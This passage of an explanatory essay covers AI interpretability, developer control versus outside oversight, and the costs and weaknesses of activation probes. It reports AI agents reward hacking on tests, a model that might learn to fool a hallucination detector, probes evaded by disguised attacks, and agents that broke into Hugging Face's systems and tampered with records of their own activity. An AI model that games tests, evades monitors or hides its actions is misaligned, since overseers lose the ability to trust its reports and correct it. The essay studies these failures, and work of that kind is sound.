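# Black-box AI models: who wants them interpretable, for what purpose, and what transparency rules could require

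## What a black-box model is and who wants it opened

A black-box model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose inputs and outputs people can see, but whose reasons for an output they cannot see directly. The cause may be the model's complexity, its owner's secrecy, or both. The large language models behind chatbots and coding agents are black boxes, and so are many of the smaller models that banks use to score loan applicants and hospitals use to rank patients by risk. The engineers who build these models, the companies that buy them, the people whose applications they are used to decide, outside testers, and regulators would all like to see inside them. These groups want to learn different things, so a method that satisfies one may not help another.

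### Why a trained network is opaque even to its maker

A bank could write an ordinary lending program as a list of rules, such as "refuse if debts exceed half of yearly income". When that program refuses someone, a programmer can point to the responsible line, because a person wrote it for that purpose. Modern AI models contain no such lines. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that these systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase borrowed from an Anthropic co-founder.

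In outline, a neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units called neurons, and each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. During training, an algorithm works through a very large body of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard notation, in which a model is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x), and a loss L(f(x), y) measures how far that output is from the correct answer y. Training is a search for weights that make the loss small, and it does not favour weights that a person could read. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers design this search but do not need to understand the mechanisms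 it produces, and almost never do.

Size is only one reason these models are hard to interpret. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's researchers looked at individual neurons in language models, a few had a clear meaning, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. This happens because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them, which makes it hard to catalogue a model neuron by neuron. A model may also learn a method that no person would have chosen. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model can score well on test photographs, and nobody could tell from the score that it relies on something unrelated to fish.

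### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why an outsider may fail to understand an algorithm. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) and many later works adopted this distinction.

The simplest reason a model is a black box is deliberate secrecy. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, may sell access through a website and keep everything else on its own servers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what only these companies hold: logs of how the model responds to users, reports of safety incidents, the data that shaped its behaviour after initial training, and the results of internal tests.

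A separate obstacle is that observers may lack technical skill. If the bank with the rule-based lending program published its code, most applicants would not understand it. Bhatt and colleagues make the same point about publishing code in general.

Some opacity comes from the method itself and remains even when the owner hides nothing and the observer is an expert. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that researchers trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where nine plus five makes two. The network solved the task with a Fourier transform, a technique that represents numbers as combinations of waves. The researchers had built the network, had access to all its weights and knew the mathematics, but they worked out its strategy only after it had learned the task.

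Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, draws a coarser distinction. As *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises it, a model can be a black box to everyone because it is complex, or only to people without access because it is proprietary. Burrell's version has the advantage of accounting for the observer's skill, and its practical purpose was to match remedies to different sources of opacity. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends this principle from single algorithms to the regulation of AI.

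Interpretability research tries to work out how models produce their outputs. It addresses the opacity of a model's method but not secrecy, since a firm could understand its model completely and tell nobody. Conversely, a company can release a model's weights and leave the model as hard to understand as before, as two releases in 2026 show. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download, modify and run, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The download, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put at 1.56 terabytes, holds 2.8 trillion parameters, the general name for a model's learned numbers. Reading them at one per second would take nearly 89,000 years and would not reveal the reasons for the model's outputs. Three months later the French company Mistral released the weights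 of a model with 1 trillion parameters, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

Whether interpretability research helps observers who lack technical skill is more debatable. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* holds that building explanations into a decision system can help with missing skill as well as with the opacity of the method, though not with secrecy. This has some merit, since an applicant needs no programming to follow a sentence that names the two facts that counted most against them. But someone has to write that sentence from research findings that take a great deal of training to understand, and a reader who cannot check it has to trust the writer. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025), which argues for making interpretability part of AI governance, acknowledges the risks that expertise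 will concentrate in well-resourced organisations and that "explanation theater", a show of explaining, will weaken audits. Interpretability research alone therefore removes only the opacity of the method, and it helps unskilled observers only if someone explains the findings to them honestly.

### The basic terms

**Interpretability** covers all methods for working out how a model produces its outputs, including the study of its internal computations. Sharkey and colleagues describe several strands. Some researchers build models simple enough to read, such as decision trees. Others try to explain why a large model made one particular decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which developed later, study a network's internal parts to learn how it solves a whole class of problems. They have no agreed formal definition of a "mechanistic description", as *There Will Be a Scientific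 Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) acknowledges, so a firm that says it understands its model has no common standard to meet. Sharkey and colleagues offer a working test, under which someone understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal, but the test does not specify whose goals count.

**A post-hoc explanation** is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. The most common type in the companies Bhatt and colleagues studied was feature importance, which estimates how much each input contributed to the result. For a refused loan, it might attribute most of the refusal to existing debt and a little to the age of the credit record. Another type, the counterfactual explanation, is an attempt to identify the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision. Because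 the explanation comes from outside the model, it may not match what the model computed.

**Alignment** means making a model pursue the aims its trainers intend. AI companies do much of this work after initial training, when, as Strauss and colleagues note, developers adjust the model using further examples and feedback from people or other AI systems. Amodei describes the underlying fear as AI systems taking harmful actions that their creators did not intend. This definition leaves open whose aims the trainers should adopt. A lending model that reliably rejects every applicant the lender would rather not serve is aligned in this sense, even if the applicants object.

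**Black-box access** is permission only to send a model inputs and observe its outputs. **White-box access** is permission to inspect and modify its weights and internal activity, and there are levels of access in between. These terms describe what an examiner may do with a model, whereas "black-box model" describes how well anyone can understand it. For example, everyone who downloads Kimi K3 has white-box access to it, but it is still a black-box model.

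### Who wants to look inside

Researchers have drawn up several lists of interested parties. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists, among others, developers who want to debug models, business owners who want to check capability and compliance, and affected people who want to contest a decision. The table below adds the parties who matter most in disputes over the largest models.

| Party | What they want to learn | What they would do with the answer |
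|---|---|---|
| The developer's engineers | Why the model fails on some inputs, and whether it relies on accidents in the data | Repair, improve and steer the product |
| Business customers | Whether the model is reliable enough for the task and lawful to use | Decide whether to buy it, and answer complaints from their own clients |
| People subject to its decisions | Why the decision went against them and what would change it | Contest the decision or seek redress |
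| Outside assessors, who test a model or check the developer's claims without working for the developer | Whether the claims hold, and what the developer's own tests missed | Report to the firm, a regulator or the public |
| Regulators | Whether the model and the firm comply with the law | Order changes or impose penalties |
| The public | What harm the models do in use, and whether anyone independent is checking | Choose products, vote and campaign |

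*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) gives the example of an insurance company that uses an AI tool to decide whether to sell someone a policy and at what price. It counts the staff who operate the tool, the company's director and the clients all as "users". That category may be good enough for designing a screen, but it is too broad for questions of oversight because it groups the director, who can change the tool, with clients, who can only accept the result.

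The parties' wishes also conflict. Regulators and auditors tend to want rigorous documentation, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that this may conflict with the simplicity end users look for, the trust managers hope to build and the efficiency developers care about. In practice, the firm has usually decided which need comes first. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations and found that most explanation tools in use served the firm's own machine-learning engineers, who used them for debugging. Of the eight deployments they described in detail, five produced explanations for engineers and three for other professionals, such as content moderators. None produced explanations for the people the model judged; those of a loan model, for example, went to loan officers.

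Many of the organisations belonged to a single non-profit network, and the interviews predate today's language models, so the proportions may well have shifted. Some of the reasons interviewees gave were also technical, such as explanations being slow to compute or risking the exposure of private data. Still, whoever pays for a tool will probably use it mostly on their own problems.

### Four questions that separate control from oversight

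Developer control is the ability of the firm that builds a model to make it behave as the firm intends. Outside oversight is examination by people the developer does not direct, who can report what they find or make the developer act on it. The same interpretability tool can serve either. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) asks researchers to specify who can act on their findings and what actions those findings allow. Four questions take that request a step further:

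1. Who chooses what to examine? An examiner confined to the developer's questions will miss whatever the developer overlooked or preferred not to ask.
2. Who sees the evidence? A summary is weaker than the records behind it, and Sharkey and colleagues caution that selective transparency can actively mislead.
3. Who may publish? Strauss and colleagues report that academic partnerships with AI companies typically require the company's approval before publication, and that companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about harms.
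4. Who can make the firm act? A finding that obliges nobody to do anything may change nothing.

If the answer to every one of these questions is the developer, then the developer is in control, however good the science is. A transparency regime is a set of rules on what a developer must disclose, to whom, who checks it, and what happens if it is false or missing. Such rules can make the answer to any of these questions someone other than the developer.

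In a hypothetical case, a lender scores applications with a neural network it built itself, and refuses a self-employed woman who has moved house three times in two years because of her score.

The lender's engineer finds the refusal in a batch of cases where the network and the loan officers disagreed. The engineer has white-box access, the training data and thousands of other applications for comparison. A feature-importance method attributes the refusal to the number of recent addresses, and further tests suggest that the network uses frequent moves as a proxy for renting in certain districts. The engineer cannot publish these findings but can take them to a manager, and the lender could retrain the network within weeks. The engineer chooses what to examine and sees the evidence, but management decides whether to act and may consider a profitable model good enough.

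The applicant receives a letter because the law in many places requires lenders to give reasons. The letter cites "insufficient time at current address", which is true but incomplete. She had no say in what the letter would explain, and she cannot spot the pattern about districts because she sees no other applications. She can publish the letter, but it proves very little. She can also complain or sue, but the lender holds the evidence that would support her.

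Now suppose that research advances until the engineer's tools give a complete and correct account of everything the network computes. This would help the engineer enormously, but the applicant would get only what the lender decided to pass on. Developer control can still help the people a model judges, as long as the firm wants the fault gone. The engineer might remove it, and the applicant's next application might then succeed without anyone outside the firm learning that there had been a fault.

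Hiring an outside assessor does not settle the matter either. If the lender picks the tests, owns the report and may ignore it, hiring an assessor changes only who sees the evidence. If the lender had bought the network from a supplier that allowed only black-box access, the lender's engineer could no longer inspect the weights or retrain them. The lender would then have to ask the supplier the four questions, and its applicants would be even further removed from the answers.

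## The developers' case: understanding a model makes it easier to control and to sell

The lender's engineer in the example could trace and repair a fault because the lender supplied the tools and access. Developers who favor interpretability argue that any firm that understands its model can find faults sooner, correct them more precisely, and sell the model to customers who would otherwise reject it.

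### The argument as its holders make it

In his April 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei traces many of AI's risks to opacity. Developers who cannot see a model's mechanisms cannot predict whether it will deceive people or seek power, and they struggle to gather solid evidence either way. They also cannot list in advance the tricks (jailbreaks) that get a model to give forbidden help, and they discover each one only when somebody tries it.

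Amodei also argues that developers lose sales because their models are opaque. Companies keep these models out of high-stakes financial work and safety-critical systems because nobody can fully set limits on their behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. In mortgage lending, the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. The arguments about control and sales both rest on the fact that nobody can say how badly an opaque model might err. A tool that set a reliable limit on those errors would therefore help both safety researchers and banks' risk managers, though for different reasons. Amodei says Anthropic will try to "apply interpretability commercially to create a unique advantage", and advises competitors who dislike the prospect to invest in interpretability themselves.

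Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded to sell interpretability tools, argues the case from the customer's side. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced a funding round in February 2026, calls the usual way of shaping models "ham-fisted and prone to bizarre failures" and says customers want to be able to design, edit and debug a model reliably before they trust it with important work. Two of the founders had been such customers. According to a company profile by Contrary Research, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam came from a recruitment software firm, where Balsam had added AI to the products and found it hard to engineer with because it was a black box.

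In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) argue to the US government that understanding AI models is a matter of national advantage. They compare interpretability to biochemistry, saying that drug companies lead their markets because they understand genes and chemistry, and would not get far by guessing at medicines. They also compare today's AI companies to AOL, which controlled internet access for millions of people but lost its position to firms such as Google that made the web understandable. Tom McGrath, one of the four contributors, co-founded Goodfire, so the submission recommends public support for a field in which he has a business.

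The submission differs from Amodei's essay in one important way, because Bau and colleagues think closed American models are holding the science back. They note that research on reasoning models had concentrated on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI did not let researchers see its models' computations. They want a technical standard that would let outsiders study a model's computations without copying its weights. The AOL comparison only weakly supports this part of their case, because Google profited from making the web easier to understand while keeping its own ranking methods secret.

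### Finding faults and correcting them

For a developer, the most obvious use of interpretability is diagnosing faults in a model. Amodei describes an exercise in which one Anthropic team planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a fault to find, and Amodei does not claim that they needed the tools to find it.

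Many of these tools start from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers separate the concepts spread across these numbers with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns each list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* gives the main step as z = TopK(Wh), where h is the original list, z is the longer one, W is a table of learned weights, and TopK keeps the largest results and sets the rest to zero. In that project, h had 4,096 numbers and z had 32,768.

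The entries that remain, called features, often match a concept a person can name. Amodei's examples include one for hedging or hesitating and another for musical genres that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

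Researchers can also follow how features act on one another. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they saw the feature for Dallas trigger one for Texas, which combined with "capital" to produce Austin. An engineer who can see such a chain can find the step that led to a wrong answer. As of April 2025, researchers had traced only a small number of chains, by hand, and Amodei expected each model to contain millions.

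Once engineers have found a feature, they can turn it up or down, which is called steering. Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Goodfire has put a related idea to more practical use and reports that it halved a language model's hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast episode with Balsam and McGrath, the company trained a small hallucination detector and used it to steer the model while it was answering and to supply part of the reward in a further round of training.

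The episode also discusses a risk of using the detector in training. A model rewarded for not triggering the detector may learn to fool it and keep making things up. Balsam and McGrath accept that this is a serious worry and say that "paranoia is a way of life" in alignment research. The risk is also commercial, since a developer could lose a working detector and believe it had fixed the model.

### How an activation monitor works

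A detector of this kind is called an activation monitor, or probe. It is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and flags a chosen kind of behaviour. Developers have put probes into paid products, so they are the best test of whether interpretability is worth its cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that Google DeepMind used to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version has five steps.

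1. The developer collects texts that do and do not contain the unwanted behaviour, and gives each one a label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.
2. It runs the texts through the model, leaving the weights unchanged, and records the activations h at a chosen layer.
3. It fits a classifier p = σ(w·h + b). The classifier multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to squeeze the total into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 3 gives a score of about 0.95, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the loss −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which for a harmful text is about 0.05 if the score is 0.95 and about 3 if the score is 0.05.
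4. It sets a threshold using a separate collection of texts. A lower threshold catches more attacks and interrupts more innocent users.
5. When the product is in use, the model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only a little arithmetic. If the score passes the threshold, the system can stop the answer or send the conversation to a slower and more careful checker.

The practical difficulty is combining the scores of many tokens. A harmful request may take up one line in a prompt the length of several books, and the harmless text around it can hide the signal. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested pooled evidence over the whole prompt and missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. A version that scored windows of ten tokens and kept the highest score missed 3%. But keeping the highest score gives a long harmless text many chances to trigger a false alarm, and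 one variant flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training the probes on long prompts is another option, but it was 22 times as expensive in the team's experiments.

Reflection AI, another developer, has built a more elaborate probe for its model Beam. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) divided more than 50,000 conversations into about a million labelled chunks, so the probe could learn where in a conversation the harm occurred. They also gave it a running memory of earlier tokens. They compared the probe, which has about 350,000 parameters, with Kimi K3, which has eight million times as many and read the same chunks as text. They set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. In new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 detected 72.7%.

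That comparison somewhat favours the probe. Beam has already done most of the text processing by the time the probe receives its activations. Kimi K3 is also a general-purpose model that had one attempt at each chunk, whereas the probe was trained specifically for this task. On short, isolated requests, the probe's advantage largely disappeared. It caught 79% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 76% and wrongly flagged 2.9%. The probe's training labels also came from a language model, which answered a long series of questions about each chunk. The developer therefore needs this slow, careful judgement only during training, and the probe applies an approximation of it to every token afterwards.

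### What monitoring costs

Rakuten, which serves more than 44 million people a month in Japan, wanted to remove names, addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. It could not train a detector on its users' private data, so Goodfire trained several detectors, called probes, on invented messages and tested them on real ones. The probes used the activations of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside the main model. The best probe scored 96% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% when the researchers asked it to find the personal data. Rakuten put the probes into service.

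This arrangement also helps companies that rent a closed model. They cannot see its activations, but they can run an open model beside it and probe that. They can then detect whether a message contains a telephone number, but they learn nothing about how the rented model reaches its answers. Goodfire also reports that a conventional classifier, smaller than Llama and trained specially for the task, did as well as the probe on one measure and better on another. But Goodfire argues that a customer can add more probes to the same small model at almost no extra cost, while a conventional classifier needs more training for each new task.

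Estimates of the saving vary enormously.

| Source | Task | Alternative | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, for Rakuten | Finding personal data | Commercial language models of comparable accuracy | 10 to 500 times |
| Goodfire, October 2026 | Monitoring a million exchanges | A language model as monitor | About 1,080 times ($185 against $200,000) |
| Kramár and colleagues | Detecting requests for cyberattacks | Gemini models as classifiers | Over 10,000 times for a probe alone, and about 50 times for a probe backed by a language model |

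Much of the variation comes from what each comparison includes. Rakuten has to run a whole extra model to obtain activations, whereas Google's probes reuse those that Gemini has already computed. The price of the alternative also matters. Goodfire reports a figure of 500 times when comparing with Claude Opus 4.1, a large and expensive model, and 10 times when comparing with the much cheaper GPT-5 Mini.

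Goodfire's claim of October 2026 works out at about a fiftieth of a cent per exchange for the probe and 20 cents for the language model. A service with ten million exchanges a day would pay roughly $675,000 a year for the probe and $730 million for the language model. Few firms would ever pay the larger sum, and the rest would check only a sample. The $185 needed to check a million exchanges with a probe would pay for language-model checks on 925 of them. The practical advantage of probes is therefore coverage, since a developer on a fixed budget can check every exchange with a probe or fewer than one in a thousand with a language model. The $185 probably covers only running the probe, in which case labelling, training and the staff who deal with alarms would cost extra.

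Alfano and colleagues measured how a probe affects a working service, which few others have done. With 64 people using Beam at once, a probe that shared the model's four graphics processors cut output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, the figure in the researchers' summary. But the developer then pays for five processors instead of four, and output per processor falls by about a fifth, so sharing looks like the better choice for most services.

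False alarms cost money too, because each one may interrupt a paying customer. The Beam probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, which would mean 5,600 interruptions per million sessions if every flag caused one. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports that its probes cut computation by a factor of about a million, but also that they can make crude errors. Its probe classed "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as a high-stakes message, apparently because of the word "emergency".

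The usual remedy is to use the probe for clear cases and a language model for doubtful ones. Kramár and colleagues found that this combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. But none of their methods stopped determined attackers, and the probe they selected missed 42% of attacks that another AI model had disguised as innocent stories.

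### Alignment as part of the product

Developers also have a commercial reason to pay for alignment, and the classic evidence is OpenAI's InstructGPT study of 2022. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that had learned to continue text and often failed to follow users' instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company changed this. Contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. Its loss for each pair of answers was −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, r₁ is the model's score for the answer the contractor preferred and r₂ is its score for the other. The loss was therefore low when the preferred answer scored much higher. Finally,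 OpenAI trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

Raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred the tuned one about 85% of the time. Tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. For a company deciding what to invest in, these results were a strong argument for alignment. OpenAI had hired and instructed the raters, and most of the requests came from its customers, so the study measured how well the model served those people. It did not cover what others affected by the answers might want.

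Tuning of this kind has since become standard, and customers now buy agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Agents have made the weakness of training on scores much more visible. A model rewarded for high scores may find ways to get them without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding agent might copy an answer it remembers, or write a program that passes the tests and fails at everything else, leaving the customer to pay for work that looks finished but isn't.

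Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) measured how common reward hacking is in three of the most capable open models: Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. On three widely used tests for agents, the researchers found it in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the test. They counted copying solutions from memory, but their description also covers models that recognised they were being evaluated or reasoned about hidden tests. Neither of these is cheating in itself, so the rate of outright cheating may be lower than these figures suggest.

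To find an internal sign of the behaviour, the researchers wrote simple examples of code that cheated and code that did not. They averaged the model's activations over each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction d, and the product d·h indicates how far new activations h point towards cheating. To check whether the direction merely reflected some accident of the examples, they searched ordinary internet text for the passages that scored highest. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests. Another described an AI system that used a nearly invisible signal to hide information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the original examples, which is good evidence that the direction tracks something like the general idea of gaming a measure, and "know" in the title need not mean more than that.

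Goodfire then built probes to detect the signal and reports that they caught cases that a language model missed when monitoring the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. A developer could use the probes to pause a training run while a hack is in progress, or to find and repair the impossible tasks and faulty tests that encourage cheating. Goodfire sells monitoring, so it benefits if the problem looks large and the remedy looks effective. But others can check the study, because it used models whose weights anyone can download.

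Developers also want to prevent misuse by customers. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's existing defences, their probe reduced the estimated share of attempts that succeeded unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe, so it would probably be less effective against live attackers.

### Regulated markets, insurance and science

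Amodei's mortgage example suggests that interpretability could open a large market, but there is little sign yet that it has. The partners Goodfire named in February 2026 were Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic, and the biology organisations Arc Institute and Prima Mente, none of them a bank or insurer. The law may also require less than interpretability research could provide. A lender can satisfy a duty to give reasons with a short letter, as the example of the self-employed applicant showed, and a simple scoring model can supply those reasons. Interpretability would matter more if regulators demanded proof that the stated reasons were the real ones.

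Insurance could become a stronger commercial pressure. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, and it quoted an underwriter who called the technology "too much of a black box". AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. A company that cannot insure a product may decide not to deploy it, so being able to show an insurer the limits of a model's errors would be a valuable selling point for its developer.

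Interpretability would solve only part of the insurers' problem. They also fear that a single fault in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Understanding the model might make such a fault less likely, but if one occurred, insurers would still face those losses all at once.

In science, customers pay for what a model has learned about the world. A model trained on biological data may have learned patterns that no researcher has noticed, and interpretability offers a way to extract them. Bau and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any person. Researchers extracted new concepts from it and taught them to grandmasters, one of whom later became world champion. Goodfire reports that it identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by examining a model built by Prima Mente. It calls this the first major finding in the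 natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model. This may be a better business than explaining loan decisions, because a drug company can test a proposed biomarker in the laboratory instead of trusting the explanation.

### Who has paid, and why

Investors have backed this argument with increasing sums. Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024 and $50 million in April 2025, the month Amodei's essay appeared. Anthropic invested in the second round. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It lists B Capital as the lead investor and Salesforce Ventures, Lightspeed and Eric Schmidt among the others.

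An accident then increased demand for interpretability and made it urgent for OpenAI to understand why its models behaved as they did. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Goodfire, the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation, and models involved in the incident also tried to tamper with records of their own activity. *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (Vuksan, 2026) credits a July case involving OpenAI's models with setting off the summer's wave of disclosures about AI agents.

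The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, from November 2026, reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff tried to understand the breaches. The price in the headline is at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. A companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, says the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

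The talks are good evidence that a developer in trouble will consider paying a lot to understand its own models. They are weaker evidence that interpretability makes money, because a buyer may want a team of rare specialists regardless of the team's current sales, and a valuation reflects what investors hope to earn later. A purchase would also have made a supplier that any company could hire part of a single developer.

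Amodei has supplied some of the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said that interpretability had had no commercial value for the first four years that Anthropic worked on it, and was only beginning to have a little. He said the company had kept a team on it because it considered the work a public good, and had published the results for others to use. His essay of the following month urges rival companies to spend more on interpretability, and introduces Anthropic's plan to gain a commercial advantage from it with the words "If it helps". He seems to have mentioned profit partly to persuade those rivals.

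Some contributors to AI safety forums have similarly argued that direct profit explains little of the field's funding. Fear of dangerous models, scientific curiosity and a company's reputation with regulators and recruits could each explain some of it. That argument fits the early years well, but it is less convincing in 2026, now that Google runs probes in Gemini, Rakuten has deployed them to protect its users' data, and OpenAI has considered spending billions.

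The products that have found buyers, however, require little understanding of the model. A probe can flag a conversation as probably being about a cyberattack even if its owner has no idea how the model would plan one. Customers will clearly pay for cheap and reliable alarms, and developers will pay for anything that makes their models behave well. There is much less evidence that either group will pay for a full account of how a model works, and most of it comes from biology.

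## The critics' case: a model its owner can control is not thereby accountable

The interpretability tools that have found buyers flag model behavior that worries whoever installed them. Critics of the industry point out that other people have different worries. They accept that interpretability and alignment can make a model easier to control, but deny that this makes its owner accountable to anyone.

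### The argument in four steps

1. Alignment and interpretability tools help make a model do what the people directing those tools want.
2. Those people usually work for the developer, which sets the training targets, holds the weights and pays for the tools.
3. A developer looks hardest for faults that cost it money, customers or reputation.
4. The tools therefore reduce accidents that hurt the developer, and do nothing by themselves about harms it profits from or prefers not to publicise.

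Suppose a company sells a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking for hours, and its engineers find the features inside the model that make users stay. They could use steering to weaken or strengthen those features equally well, and the company would choose which to do based on its business plan.

The weakest step in the critics' argument is the claim that developers look hardest at faults that hurt their own business. Only evidence about how companies behave can settle this, and many harms to other people also hurt the developer. A lender caught discriminating may face lawsuits, and a chatbot maker whose product hurts children may lose customers. As lawsuits and bad publicity make more harms expensive, developers have reason to prevent more of them. The critics therefore need to show that firms still lose little money, or even profit, from an important class of harms they cause.

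### What AI companies publish

Strauss and colleagues looked for such evidence in May 2025 by examining what developers choose to study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the language model sorted into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts. The companies' papers were concentrated in alignment and in testing, most of which happens before a model's release. Strauss and colleagues concluded that only academics were still paying attention to ethics and bias.

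They also searched all the papers for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found such words in 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%). These totals are smaller than 9,439 because the researchers divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety.

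The gap between companies and universities is small. The five companies published 67 such papers in more than five years, and at the universities' rate they would have published about 93. The breakdown by topic supports the critics better.

| Topic | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
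| Hallucinations and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote about hallucinations and coding errors at twice the universities' rate, but about misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate. The critics would expect this pattern, because paying customers notice hallucinations and complain, while misinformation mostly harms people who have no contract with the developer. However, it rests on only 24 company papers about errors and 8 about misinformation. Neither companies nor universities published anything on people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them, even though Character.AI, a chatbot company outside the study, was already facing lawsuits over teenagers who had done so.

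The method has several weaknesses. The listed medical search terms include "hospital" and "clinician" but not "patient" or "diagnosis", so the search probably missed relevant papers from both groups. The language model could give each paper only one category, and it put some papers on flattery under alignment, which exaggerates the concentration of papers in that category. Strauss and colleagues name the model as o3-mini in one place and o4-mini in another, and they don't describe checking its choices against human judgement. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also used a language model to classify papers, but they checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

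The sample also lacks 92 abstracts, and the researchers did not search Meta's website. They found that the full InstructGPT paper, one of the most cited works on alignment, was missing too. Google DeepMind contributed 969 of the 1,527 company papers, so the corporate figures mostly describe one firm. The data end before the agent incidents of 2026, which led several developers to publish reports on what their models had done.

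Developers can reply that papers are a poor measure of work. A company may study its users' conversations and fix what it finds without ever publishing the results. The companies also devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for the universities. This is a fair answer to the charge of neglect, but it doesn't answer the critics' point about accountability, because only the company can use a finding it never publishes.

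### Whom the explanations serve

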